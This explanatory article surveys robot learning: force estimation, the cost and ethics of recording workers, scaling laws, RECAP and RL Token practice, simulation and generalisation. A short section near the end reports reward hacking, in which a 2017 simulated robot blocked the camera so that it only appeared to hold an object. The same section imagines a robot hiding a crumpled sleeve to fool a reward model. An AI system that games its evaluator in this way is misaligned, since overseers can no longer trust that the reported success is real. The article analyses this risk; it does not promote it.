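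Companies can also add touch sensors to a robot, as Figure has done in its robot's fingertips. But the videos in Index don't record touch, so the robot has to learn from other data what the sensor readings mean.

Some force information is available without any new sensors. Oh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FACTR 2*, estimate it from the electric current in the arm's motors. Current shows how much torque (turning force) each motor is producing. Most of that torque goes into moving the arm itself, so the researchers trained a small network to predict how much the arm would need if it touched nothing. The rest must come from contact:

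$$\tau_{\text{contact}} = K I - f(\text{recent motion}),$$

where $I$ is the current, $K$ is a constant for the motor and $f$ is the network. Training took one minute and needed ten minutes of data from the arm moving freely. On a $30,000 Franka arm, which has built-in torque sensors to compare against, the estimates were off by 0.547 newton-metres on average while a person pushed the arm. An older estimation method was off by 1.471. The new method also works on a $2,500 Piper arm that has no such sensors.

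The estimates let an operator feel contact during teleoperation, and the 20 people in a user study found this easier than working with the other sensor-free methods. The researchers also used the estimates to identify which moments in a demonstration involved contact, then trained more on those moments and on the second before each one. With 250 demonstrations per task, this improved progress on five tasks, including screwing on caps and assembling Lego, by over 17% compared with earlier policies that used force.

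Most of that benefit came from the second before contact, when the robot has to line things up. Average progress was 82% when training emphasised only those moments and 67% when it emphasised only the contact itself. Oh and colleagues confirm part of Brooks's argument, because force data clearly improved the robots, but they also show that cheap hardware can supply some of that data. Measuring torque at the joints is still a poor substitute for sensing at the fingertips. At the end of a 60-centimetre arm, an error of 0.547 newton-metres is about the weight of a 90-gram object, so the robot has no chance of detecting a match starting to slip.

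### Why language models had it easier

Most of the text used to pretrain language models had already been written for other purposes, and companies could copy it for almost nothing. It was also in the form that the model had to produce. No similar data existed for robots. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is very difficult to recover precise finger movements from it. Robotics companies have to arrange most of their recordings themselves, which makes robot pretraining more like the later stages of language-model training, when labs pay people to write and rate answers.

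易 reports that data recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour in China. At that price, 100,000 years of it would cost roughly $13 billion to $38 billion, which is comparable to what robotics companies raised in the first half of 2026. But even JD's 10 million hours would amount to only about 1,100 years. Repetitive recordings also add little, so a company that wanted 100,000 useful years would have to find enough different people doing enough different things.

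### Recording people at work and at home

The people who make the recordings get only a small share of that price. One Chinese platform pays a base rate of 20 yuan (about $3) per usable hour. Renting the camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day, so the first one or two usable hours each day may only cover the rental. Pay also varies between countries. According to Valori's *Filmare i propri gesti per addestrare i robot*, someone in the United States received $80 for filming two hours of housework, while a housewife in Chennai earns 250 rupees (about $2.60) an hour.

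Some workers aren't paid for the recordings and don't know what the camera is for. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month packing goods in a textile factory in southern India. Her employer had told her to wear a camera three times, but she learned from NPR's reporter that the footage was for training robots. Valori also cites a Guardian investigation of six Indian factories where workers received no pay for the recordings. None of the companies that responded said they had asked the workers themselves for consent. One seamstress's camera also recorded her conversations with colleagues.

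Before a worker records training data for robots, someone hands them a camera, which is an obvious moment to explain the purpose, ask for consent and agree on pay. There was no equally obvious moment with the authors who have complained that AI companies used their writing without permission, because that text was already public.

Training videos filmed in homes may show people other than the person who agreed to the recording. The New York start-up Shift offers free cleaning if its cleaners can film the work with head-mounted cameras, according to the OECD's *Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data* (2026). The company reportedly anonymises personal data, but a video of someone's home can show their family, post and medicines, and could still identify the household after names and faces are removed.

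DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that many of the Indian factory workers also fear for their jobs. The threat may not be immediate. Ravi Shankar, whose company Objectways collects such footage in India, told NPR that robots would cost more than workers there, and a researcher who calls the practice exploitation agreed about the cost. But the footage can also train robots for countries with higher wages, where robots may become cheaper than workers much sooner.

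## Whether more data makes robots predictably better

JD's plan to collect 10 million hours of video is easier to justify if the company can work out in advance how much the extra data will help. Language-model developers can make forecasts like this. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its training data grows. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. For data, the law is

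$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the error on text that the model hasn't seen, $D$ is the amount of training data, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, which is close to the value for language models. Doubling the data multiplies the error by $2^{-0.1}$, or about 0.93, so an error of 3.0 falls to 2.8. The next doubling cuts it by another 7%, to 2.6. Halving the error takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much data.

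These gains were small for so much data, but they were predictable. Developers could train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the error of a much larger model before paying to train it. The models also became more useful as their error fell, although the formula doesn't guarantee this. Generalist gives the example of GPT-2, which was hard to turn into a useful product, and its larger successor GPT-3, which was good enough to write advertising copy. The company expects its robot models to improve in the same way.

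### Generalist's scaling law

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, presents a scaling law for robots. At the time, the company had 270,000 hours of recorded physical work and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. It pretrained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of this data, then post-trained each copy on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. It measured how far each copy's predicted actions were from what people had done in recordings the model hadn't seen.

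More pretraining data reduced this error on all 16 sets. The results for clothes handling fit the same formula as for language models, with $D$ as the number of recorded movements. Generalist used the formula to forecast the error after a billion movements.

Generalist also compared models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters. The smallest soon stopped improving, which the company calls ossification, while the larger two kept learning. Language models show the same effect at around 10 million parameters, and Generalist takes the difference as a sign that physical skill needs more computation than abstract reasoning, as Moravec's paradox suggests. This inference seems weak, because a robot model also needs parameters to interpret camera images, which a text model doesn't, and three model sizes are too few to locate a threshold.

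Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots. With only 5.6 hours of task data, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. The highest success rates, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data. However, the fitted law describes prediction error rather than task completion, which is what customers care about.

### Why a lower error can mean a worse robot

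In the earlier obstacle example, half of the demonstrations pass on the left, at −1, and half on the right, at +1. A policy that picks a side at random never hits the obstacle, but its average squared error is 2, because half the time it picks the opposite side from the demonstration, for a squared error of 4. A policy that always steers down the middle crashes every time, yet its average squared error is only 1.

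Prediction error also covers only the situations in people's recordings, so it doesn't measure how well a robot recovers from its own mistakes. It is averaged over every moment, although some matter much more than others. In the belt-fitting task in *FACTR 2*, a standard policy's error was higher just before and during contact than when the arm was moving freely. A model could lower its average error by predicting free movement better, without improving at contact.

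A policy with lower prediction error can perform worse on a real robot. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared training all the weights in the part of a policy that processes images with training only a small number of added weights. Training only the added weights gave a lower prediction error (0.0049 compared with 0.006), but the real robot then scored 0.72 at pouring water, compared with 0.90 when all the weights were trained.

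How datasets rank also depends on the error measure. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets using both squared error and reverse KL divergence, which compares the whole spread of actions a policy might produce with the demonstrated action. On tasks taken from real workplaces, the dataset that ranked last by squared error ranked first by reverse KL divergence.

Other researchers have found that error is a good guide to how well robots perform. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video. The error fell almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of the hours and strongly predicted a real robot's performance. *UniWAM* (2026) reports a similar match for up to 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without human video.

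*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) suggests how both findings can be true. It tested four kinds of policy on a cheap robot arm, each trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Policies with lower error succeeded more often, but only because adding demonstrations both reduced error and increased success. Among versions of a policy trained on the same demonstrations, lower error did not predict more success. A company can therefore use falling error as a sign that more data is helping, but error is a poor way to choose between two designs trained on the same data.

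### Studies that measured task performance

Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by having people score the robots. They published their study a year before GEN-0, so Generalist's claim that it was the first to show scaling laws in robotics is wrong. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. In the main experiment, people poured water or put a computer mouse on its pad in 32 places, with different objects in each. The researchers trained policies on between 1 and 32 of these combinations and tested each policy in 8 new places, with two new sets of objects in each. The testers didn't know which policy they were scoring.

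The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score fell roughly as a power law as the number of places and objects grew. Extra demonstrations in the same places helped much less. With all 32 combinations of place and object, performance stopped improving at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per combination. The researchers used this result to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people recorded demonstrations for one afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded in about 90% of attempts in new places.

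The policy for the mouse task scored about 0.93 after training in 32 places, but Lin and colleagues' formula predicts that it would need 1,191 places to score 0.99. They haven't tested this prediction. Each of their policies did only one task, so the study can't show how many tasks a general-purpose robot has to practise before it can do new ones.

Demonstrations of the same task may matter more when the task requires precision. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the failure rate on three tasks, including putting a peg in a hole, fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. The number needed for a given success rate rose steeply as the tolerance got tighter.

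In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested whether variety also helps a model that does several household tasks. It trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places. Each version was trained on the same number of different examples, so only the number of places changed. The robots then put dishes in a sink, packed a drawer, put away laundry and made a bed in mock homes that were new to them. Average performance generally improved with more places.

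The version trained on 104 other places did about as well as one the researchers trained on data from the test homes themselves. This suggests that about a hundred homes were enough to make a new home nearly as easy as a familiar one for these tasks. But if the robot still makes mistakes in homes it has trained in, recording in more homes probably won't fix them.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, directly tested how the amount of training data affects robot performance. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model pretrained on over 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. Because of limited computing power, the scaling tests used at most about 20,000 of those hours. Every version received the same post-training on robot data. The robots then did four tasks, including putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in new rooms with new objects.

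| Pretraining on gripper recordings | Success rate in new rooms |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

Larger models also did better. With 20,000 hours of data, the versions with about 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of attempts. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success also rose as pretraining grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, across 25 tasks and three types of robot.

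Guo and colleagues see no sign that performance stops improving with more data. But between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, each doubling of the data reduced the failure rate by only about a fifth. If that rate continued, 100,000 hours would bring the success rate to about 85%, and reaching 99% would take roughly 800 million hours. These figures are not reliable forecasts, because they extrapolate far beyond three measurements. But they suggest that more pretraining of the same kind is a very slow way to make a robot reliable, and that companies will also need task-specific data or better methods.

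### What pretraining is for

Skild AI argues that with enough data from the task, a policy trained from scratch can match the best performance of a fine-tuned foundation model, and it asks what the point of pretraining is. If Skild is right, a company that wants a robot to do one job for years could skip the foundation model and train a policy from scratch on extensive data from that job.

Skild cites *FACTR 2* for this, but the paper doesn't test it. *FACTR 2* compares ways of using force data. In all of its policies, the part that processes images is pretrained but the part that produces actions isn't, and none of them is a fine-tuned robot foundation model.

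Other papers provide better evidence for Skild's claim. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compared π0.5 with three smaller policies on one pick-and-place task. π0.5 did much better than the others with a few dozen demonstrations, but with a hundred or more, a small network trained from scratch did at least as well. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* reports that in a similar set-up with 12 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts and the small network in one. With 100 demonstrations, the small network succeeded in 37.

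This was an easy task, and the result depends on how well the researchers fine-tuned the large model. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, changing which of the model's weights were trained raised its success rate from 4% to 65%. Still, Skild is probably right about simple jobs in a fixed place.

Pretraining reduces the amount of task data a robot needs. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their full model on four new tasks, including refilling a printer and loading laundry, with an average of nine hours of data per task. The model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5. With four times as much data, every model they compared succeeded in every attempt at the easiest task, packing a box, so the choice of pretrained model no longer mattered for that task.

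More data also helps when conditions change. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) increased pretraining on first-person video from 100 to 50,000 hours. The success rate stayed between 87% and 89% in familiar conditions but rose from 49% to 73% in unfamiliar scenes. A company that tested its robot only in familiar conditions would have missed this improvement.

The strongest evidence against Skild's argument comes from *π0.5*. A model trained directly on data from the test homes, but without the rest of the pretraining mix, did much worse than the full model. Data from the test homes alone wasn't enough for those household tasks, although more of it might have been.

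Skild believes pretraining should teach robots to learn a task from an example in the model's input (in-context learning), so that they need no task-specific training. Even if that works, fine-tuning with fewer demonstrations would still be valuable for jobs where one example isn't enough.

### Why the language-model laws are stronger evidence

Kaplan and colleagues varied the amount of text about a thousandfold. *EgoScale* tests five amounts of data over a 20-fold range, and *IronMind* (2026), which studies pretraining for humanoid robots, covers a 40-fold range. Over ranges this narrow, different formulas can fit equally well. Generalist's power law cuts the error by the same percentage with each doubling of data, while the straight lines in *EgoScale* and *IronMind* subtract the same amount each time. Those lines must bend somewhere, because they would otherwise eventually predict an error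 below zero.

Outsiders could also check the language-model results, because anyone with enough computing power could train models on public text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind did this and concluded that developers should use much more data for a given model size than Kaplan's team had recommended. Nobody outside Generalist can repeat the GEN-0 experiment in the same way, because the company owns the recordings. Generalist also chose the test tasks, so it could have measured honestly and still picked tasks that suit its data.

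No one can combine the companies' curves into a general law, either. *IronMind* reports that its error falls by 0.058 for every tenfold increase in data, but that number depends on how the researchers measure and scale the movements. The same improvement on another robot could produce a different number.

The largest uncertainty is how much of the improvement comes from more hours of data and how much from more varied data. A company that goes from 10,000 hours to 20,000 usually also adds new homes, objects and people. Lin and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the variety. If that also holds for larger models, a company that doubles its hours by filming the same factories for longer should expect less improvement than the curve predicts.

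## How robots improve through practice

More recordings of people can't fully prepare a robot for its own mistakes, because people who do a task well rarely get into the situations those mistakes create. Suppose a robot making espresso picks up the portafilter (the metal basket with a handle that holds the coffee) at a slight angle. It then has to lock the portafilter into the machine with a crooked grip, which nobody in the recordings had to do. Practice gives the robot data from these situations.

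### How small errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bounds on how much such mistakes can cost. Suppose an attempt lasts $T$ steps and each step costs at most 1. A policy $\pi$ learns by copying an expert $\pi^*$, and in the situations the expert encounters, it picks a different action at an average rate of $\varepsilon$. Its expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

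$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The extra cost compared with the expert is called regret. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 500$, which is ten seconds at 50 actions a second, the regret can reach 250. In this worst case, all the mistakes fall on the first step, so the policy gets its first action wrong half of the time. It never recovers, so each of those attempts goes wrong for all 500 steps. If the mistakes are spread evenly and the policy still never recovers, the average regret is about 107.

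Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger to reduce this cost. The policy controls the robot, an expert provides the right action for each situation the policy reaches, and these examples join the training data for the next version. If a policy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations it gets itself into, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If $u$ is 1, the regret in the example is at most 0.5. If the expert needs ten steps to get back on track, it is about 5. But if the robot has dropped a glass, even the expert can't recover. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 250 again.

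Copying can do better than the first bound's worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied policies trained to maximise the log-probability of the expert's actions, as language models are. For these policies, regret grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$ if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the network can represent the expert's behaviour. This may help explain why language models can write long texts after learning mainly by imitation.

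A robot's continuous actions make this harder. A language model can output the same token as the text it learned from, but a policy that outputs joint angles will almost never match a demonstrated angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps, whereas with discrete tokens they grow at most polynomially. For example, an error that grows by 1% at each step is about 145 times as large after 500 steps, so a tenth of a millimetre becomes more than a centimetre.

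This can happen even if the machine naturally settles after a disturbance. The demonstrations show only how it behaves along the expert's path. Two machines can behave the same on that path but need different corrections when they stray from it, and a correction that steadies one can push the other further away.

The result applies to simple policies that compute one smooth action at a time from the current state. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that action chunks prevent the exponential growth in error if the machine is stable without the policy's feedback. That stability is a reasonable assumption for an arm whose PD controller drives each joint to a target position. The policy doesn't react to its own small errors within a chunk, so they have time to fade.

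For less stable machines, Zhang and colleagues prove that it helps to add random noise to some of the expert's actions during the demonstrations. The recordings then show how the expert corrects small deviations. In a simulated running task, this worked about as well as repeatedly asking the expert for corrections.

Models such as π0 already use chunks, which may partly explain how well they work. But these techniques only bring a robot closer to the people it copies. To become faster or more reliable than its demonstrations, it needs some way to identify which of its own actions worked well.

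### How RECAP learns from good and bad attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP, which Physical Intelligence used to train the model π\*0.6. After the usual pretraining and some demonstrations of the task, it works like this:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a teleoperator takes over to correct a mistake.
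2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The value function's predictions are used to label each action as better or worse than a threshold.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its text input.
5. When the robot works, its input always contains the label for "better".

The value function is trained on a reward of −1 for each step, 0 for a successful ending and a large negative number for a failed one. In a successful attempt, the total future reward is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value function divides the possible totals into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each, much as a language model does for tokens. The average over the bins, weighted by probability, is the value $V$.

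To judge an action, RECAP compares the value at that moment with the value one second (50 steps) later:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. The result is called the advantage. Suppose the robot is about to pick up the portafilter and the value function expects another 6,000 steps. If the robot grips it straight, the estimate a second later is 5,900. The advantage is −50 − 5,900 + 6,000 = 50, so the robot has gained 50 steps. If it grips the portafilter at an angle, the estimate rises to 6,200 and the advantage is −250.

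Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a blog post about the same work, uses the portafilter to explain why this comparison matters. The robot gets stuck only when it tries to insert the portafilter, but the mistake was its grip. The value function can assign a low value to a bad grip immediately, because such grips led to delays or failure in earlier attempts.

For most tasks, Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counted as better. They always counted human corrections as better. The labels are the words "Advantage: positive" and "Advantage: negative", and the researchers left them out 30% of the time so that the policy also learned how the robot normally behaves. They could then combine the two kinds of prediction:

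$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose the robot has gripped the portafilter straight 40% of the time and at an angle 60% of the time. The labels aren't perfect, so 80% of the straight grips and 20% of the angled ones count as positive. Of all grips, 32% are then straight and labeled positive, and 12% are angled and labeled positive. With the usual setting, $\beta = 1$, a policy that receives the positive label therefore grips straight 73% of the time. With $\beta = 2$ this rises to 91%, but high values of $\beta$ can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

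Unlike many reinforcement learning methods, RECAP doesn't need exact action probabilities, which flow matching can't easily provide. On T-shirts and shorts, the researchers compared RECAP with two alternatives trained on the same data. One was PPO, a standard method that makes successful actions more probable in small steps, and the other imitated good actions more strongly than bad ones. Both completed far fewer items per hour than RECAP.

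### What π\*0.6 gained from practice

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput (successful completions per hour). They compared the final model with π0.5, π0.6 and earlier stages of π\*0.6. The table shows the final model's gains over the version of π\*0.6 that had trained on demonstrations of the task but had not practised it.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts used for practice | Change in throughput | Final success rate |
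|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | Up 50% | Over 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450, plus 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | 414, plus 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Over 90% |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 seconds | 600, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Doubled | About 90% for folding and labelling |

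The failure rate roughly halved on the varied laundry and espresso tasks. The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that the robot can learn from its own attempts, because its practice on that task included no human corrections. On the boxes, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so a company that stopped after one round could have concluded that practice didn't help.

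The researchers also tested whether practice could remove one mistake. They laid out an orange T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The researchers say it learned this without human corrections, but the paper's appendix lists 658 corrected attempts for the same test, so it is unclear how much people contributed.

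None of the comparisons gave a robot the same number of extra hours of ordinary demonstrations, so some of the gain might have come from more data on the task. But more demonstrations probably wouldn't have made the robot faster than its teachers, whereas RECAP's value function directly rewards speed.

In a longer demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, according to the paper. Physical Intelligence's blog post says it worked from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. Neither gives the number of drinks or failures, so the run shows that the robot can work for many hours but not how often it fails.

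### Practising only the hardest few seconds

RECAP retrains a model with billions of parameters after each round of attempts. For a task such as plugging in a cable, most of the movement may already work, and the robot only needs to improve the last few millimetres. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this that updates a much smaller network while the robot practises.

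The researchers first fine-tuned π0.6 on one to ten hours of demonstrations per task and then froze it. They added a small network that compresses the model's internal representation of the scene into a single vector, the RL token. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the original representation from the token, so that the token keeps the important information.

Two small networks then learn from practice. The critic estimates how likely a movement is to lead to success, giving more credit to quicker success. The actor receives the RL token and the ten actions that π0.6 proposes for the next fifth of a second, and edits those actions. Its training minimises

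$$L = -Q(x,a) + \lambda\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2,$$

where $Q$ is the critic's score, $x$ is the RL token together with the robot's position, $a$ is the edited movement and $\tilde a$ is the original proposal. The second term discourages the actor from moving far from π0.6's proposal unless the critic expects a clear benefit. In half of the training examples, the actor doesn't receive the proposal, so it can't succeed just by copying it.

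The researchers tested this on installing a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and a network cable. The robot practised each task 400 to 1,000 times, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of data. On the hardest part of the screw task, its success rate rose from 20% to 65%. Success rates for the whole task were lower, because the robot could also fail earlier, for example when picking up the screwdriver.

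π0.6 could already insert the network cable reliably, but practice made it faster. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports a median insertion time of 66 steps (1.3 seconds) after practice, compared with 228 steps (4.6 seconds) before it and 146 steps (2.9 seconds) for human teleoperators. Before practice, the robot often approached the port, backed off and tried again. Afterwards, it usually pushed the connector straight in. If it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector until it slipped into place, a technique no one had demonstrated to it.

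Action chunks were important here too. The difficult part of a task lasts 250 to 1,000 steps, and the robot receives a reward only at the end. Choosing ten actions at a time reduces this to 25 to 100 decisions, so it is easier to work out which ones mattered. Two earlier methods that choose single actions failed to learn the cable task. One of them, HIL-SERL, was designed for 10 actions a second in a confined workspace, so its failure at 50 actions a second in an open workspace doesn't show that it is generally worse.

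### Practising in simulation

In a simulator, robots can fall over millions of times without breaking. The main problem is that no simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's inaccuracies. Developers therefore vary the physics during training, for example by changing the robot's weight, balance and motor response, a method called domain randomisation. A policy that works across all these variations may also work on the real robot, if the robot's physics falls within the range covered in training.

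In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one walking policy at Skild AI on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. None was an exact copy of a commercial robot. Training rewarded the policy for moving at the requested speed and staying upright, and penalized it for bouncing, tilting, sudden joint movements and high torque.

LocoFormer has to infer which body it is controlling from how the body responds, because its input doesn't identify the body. It uses a memory of up to 18 seconds, which can include earlier falls. Its weights don't change as it does this, so the process is a form of in-context learning.

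The researchers tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten existing robot designs that it hadn't trained on. They scored how far each robot got towards a goal, with 1 as the maximum. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 straight away and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, close to the 0.99 of policies trained separately for each robot. A version that received a description of the body but had a shorter memory averaged 0.78. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, this version scored 0.07, while LocoFormer scored 0.87.

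LocoFormer also worked on real robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it learned to walk on the other three legs within two or three seconds. When they removed its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began moving forward by swinging its thighs widely. In another test, a two-legged robot without working ankles fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often LocoFormer adapts successfully.

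Robots learned to walk in simulation before they learned to use their hands there, for several reasons. A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, and it can often walk without cameras by sensing its joints and balance. Using a hand depends much more on contact, which simulators model poorly. It is also easy to write a formula that scores whether a robot is walking at the right speed, but hard to write one that scores how neatly it folded a shirt. And a walking robot can often correct a slightly bad step with the next one, but a robot that drops and breaks a glass cannot undo the mistake.

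The variety is also harder to create. Liu and colleagues designed their range of robot bodies by hand and warn that this may be difficult for other kinds of task. A general-purpose hand would need to train on thousands of realistic objects, many of them soft. OpenAI's Dactyl hand showed in 2018, a year before it solved the Rubik's cube, that training in simulation could work for hands, but it only had to turn a block. Skild AI has since applied learning from context to hands in S1, which learns from a video instead of the robot's own earlier attempts.

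Vision-language-action models can also practise in simulation. RLinf's *πRL* reports that π0's success rate rose from 38.4% to 78.8% on one set of simulated tasks and from 50.8% to 85.8% on another. On a third set it rose only from 57.5% to 61.7%. These scores are all from simulation, so they don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a real robot.

### Why language models can practise more

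Language-model labs use reinforcement learning heavily for mathematics and programming, where many attempts can run at once and a program can check the results. Each new attempt simply starts from the same text.

Robots get much less practice in the real world than in simulation. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) used 512 simulated attempts for each of 100 training steps, or 51,200 in total. At one minute per attempt, a single real robot would need about 36 days without a break to do the same. When they trained real robots, they collected 20 attempts per task in each round.

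With so few attempts, the robot has to learn something new from each one. Kong and colleagues found that a policy's attempts became more and more alike during training. In simulation, training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 attempts worked as well as training on all of them. Discarding half of a real robot's attempts would be wasteful, so their method makes the attempts more varied by giving the policy one of six extra tokens, each linked to a different way of doing the task.

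After two rounds of practice with human corrections, the robot folded clothes successfully in 95% of tests, compared with 75% for π0.5 without practice. A similar method without the tokens reached 90%. Each result comes from 20 attempts, so using the tokens gave only one more success on this task, while the benefit of practice is clearer.

Much of the time spent on real-world practice goes to setting up the next attempt. Physical Intelligence needed two hours to collect 15 minutes of data on the network cable task, because of resets and other overhead. Failed attempts also wear out the robot and the objects. A company could add more robots, but it would need more people to reset the scenes unless the robots learned to do that themselves.

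Judging a robot's success is also harder. In RECAP's tests, people rated several aspects of each attempt, and researchers combined these ratings into one label. Language models have a similar problem with essays or advice, where no program can reliably check quality. But they can practise extensively on problems whose answers are easy to check, and few household tasks are like that.

### Whether robots exploit their rewards

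A system trained by reinforcement learning may find a way to earn its reward without doing what its designers wanted. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgements of short video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Neither Amin and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report anything similar in their real robots. Both methods leave limited room for it, because people judged the results and the robots stayed fairly close to behaviour from demonstrations or earlier attempts. Wiggling the network connector was unexpected, but it did plug in the cable. Still, the reward measured only whether and how quickly the connector went in, so it did not penalize wear on the port.

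The risk could grow as companies automate this process. Both papers suggest replacing some of the human work, and Xu and colleagues mention reward models, which are networks that evaluate success. A robot could then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For example, if the model evaluated folded shirts using only a camera above the table, the robot could earn full marks by hiding a crumpled sleeve under the rest of the shirt.

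## Performing tasks that were not in the training data

Practice makes a robot better at tasks it can already attempt. A general-purpose robot would also have to do things that nobody recorded and it never practised. Companies call such tasks "unseen" or "zero-shot", but these words cover four kinds of novelty:

- New objects or rooms, such as washing an unfamiliar plate in someone else's kitchen.
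- A new robot body, such as folding a shirt with arms that nobody has used for folding.
- A new combination of known skills, such as opening an appliance and putting a potato in it, when the recordings show each step only in other tasks.
- A new skill, which is a movement that appears nowhere in the data, such as flipping a pancake when the recordings show nothing being flipped.

New rooms are probably the easiest kind of novelty for a robot to handle. After training on recordings from about a hundred homes, π0.5 did some chores nearly as well in a new home as in a familiar one. Its successor π0.7 can handle less predictable requests. Ai and colleagues gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its data, and it followed clearly more of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6 did. Much of the evidence on other kinds of novelty comes from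 π0.7, released in April 2026, and from GEN-1.5 and S1, both released that August.

### Labelling good and bad recordings

To cover many tasks, a company needs a lot of data, and some of it will show slow, clumsy or failed attempts. A policy that imitates all of it will sometimes be slow and clumsy too. Companies often remove the bad recordings, but those also contain useful information, such as what a shirt looks like after a poor grip.

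π0.7 trains on the bad recordings as well, with labels in the text prompt that describe how each attempt went. Speed is the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. Quality is a score from 1 to 5. A third label marks whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment, such as missing a grasp. In one example, the prompt names the task (peeling vegetables) and the subtask (picking up the peeler), then continues "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." At 50 steps a second, 8,000 steps is 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

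Suppose 300 of 1,000 shirt-folding recordings have a quality score of 5. Without labels, a policy that copies the data folds that well only about 30% of the time. With labels, it learns how good attempts differ from bad ones, and it still learns how cloth moves from all 1,000 recordings. When the robot works, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a time shorter than about 85% of the recordings for that task. RECAP's "Advantage: positive" label works similarly, but a value function produces it, whereas people provide π0.7's quality and mistake labels.

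Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models with and without labels on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Adding lower-ranked demonstrations kept improving performance for models trained with labels, but could reduce it for models trained without them.

The labels also let one model learn from several specialists. π0.7 trained on attempts by earlier models, including π\*0.6's attempts at making espresso, doing laundry and building boxes. It roughly matched the success rates of the separate π\*0.6 models for these tasks and was faster at varied laundry and box building. Versions without the labels or without the earlier models' attempts did worse on all the tasks.

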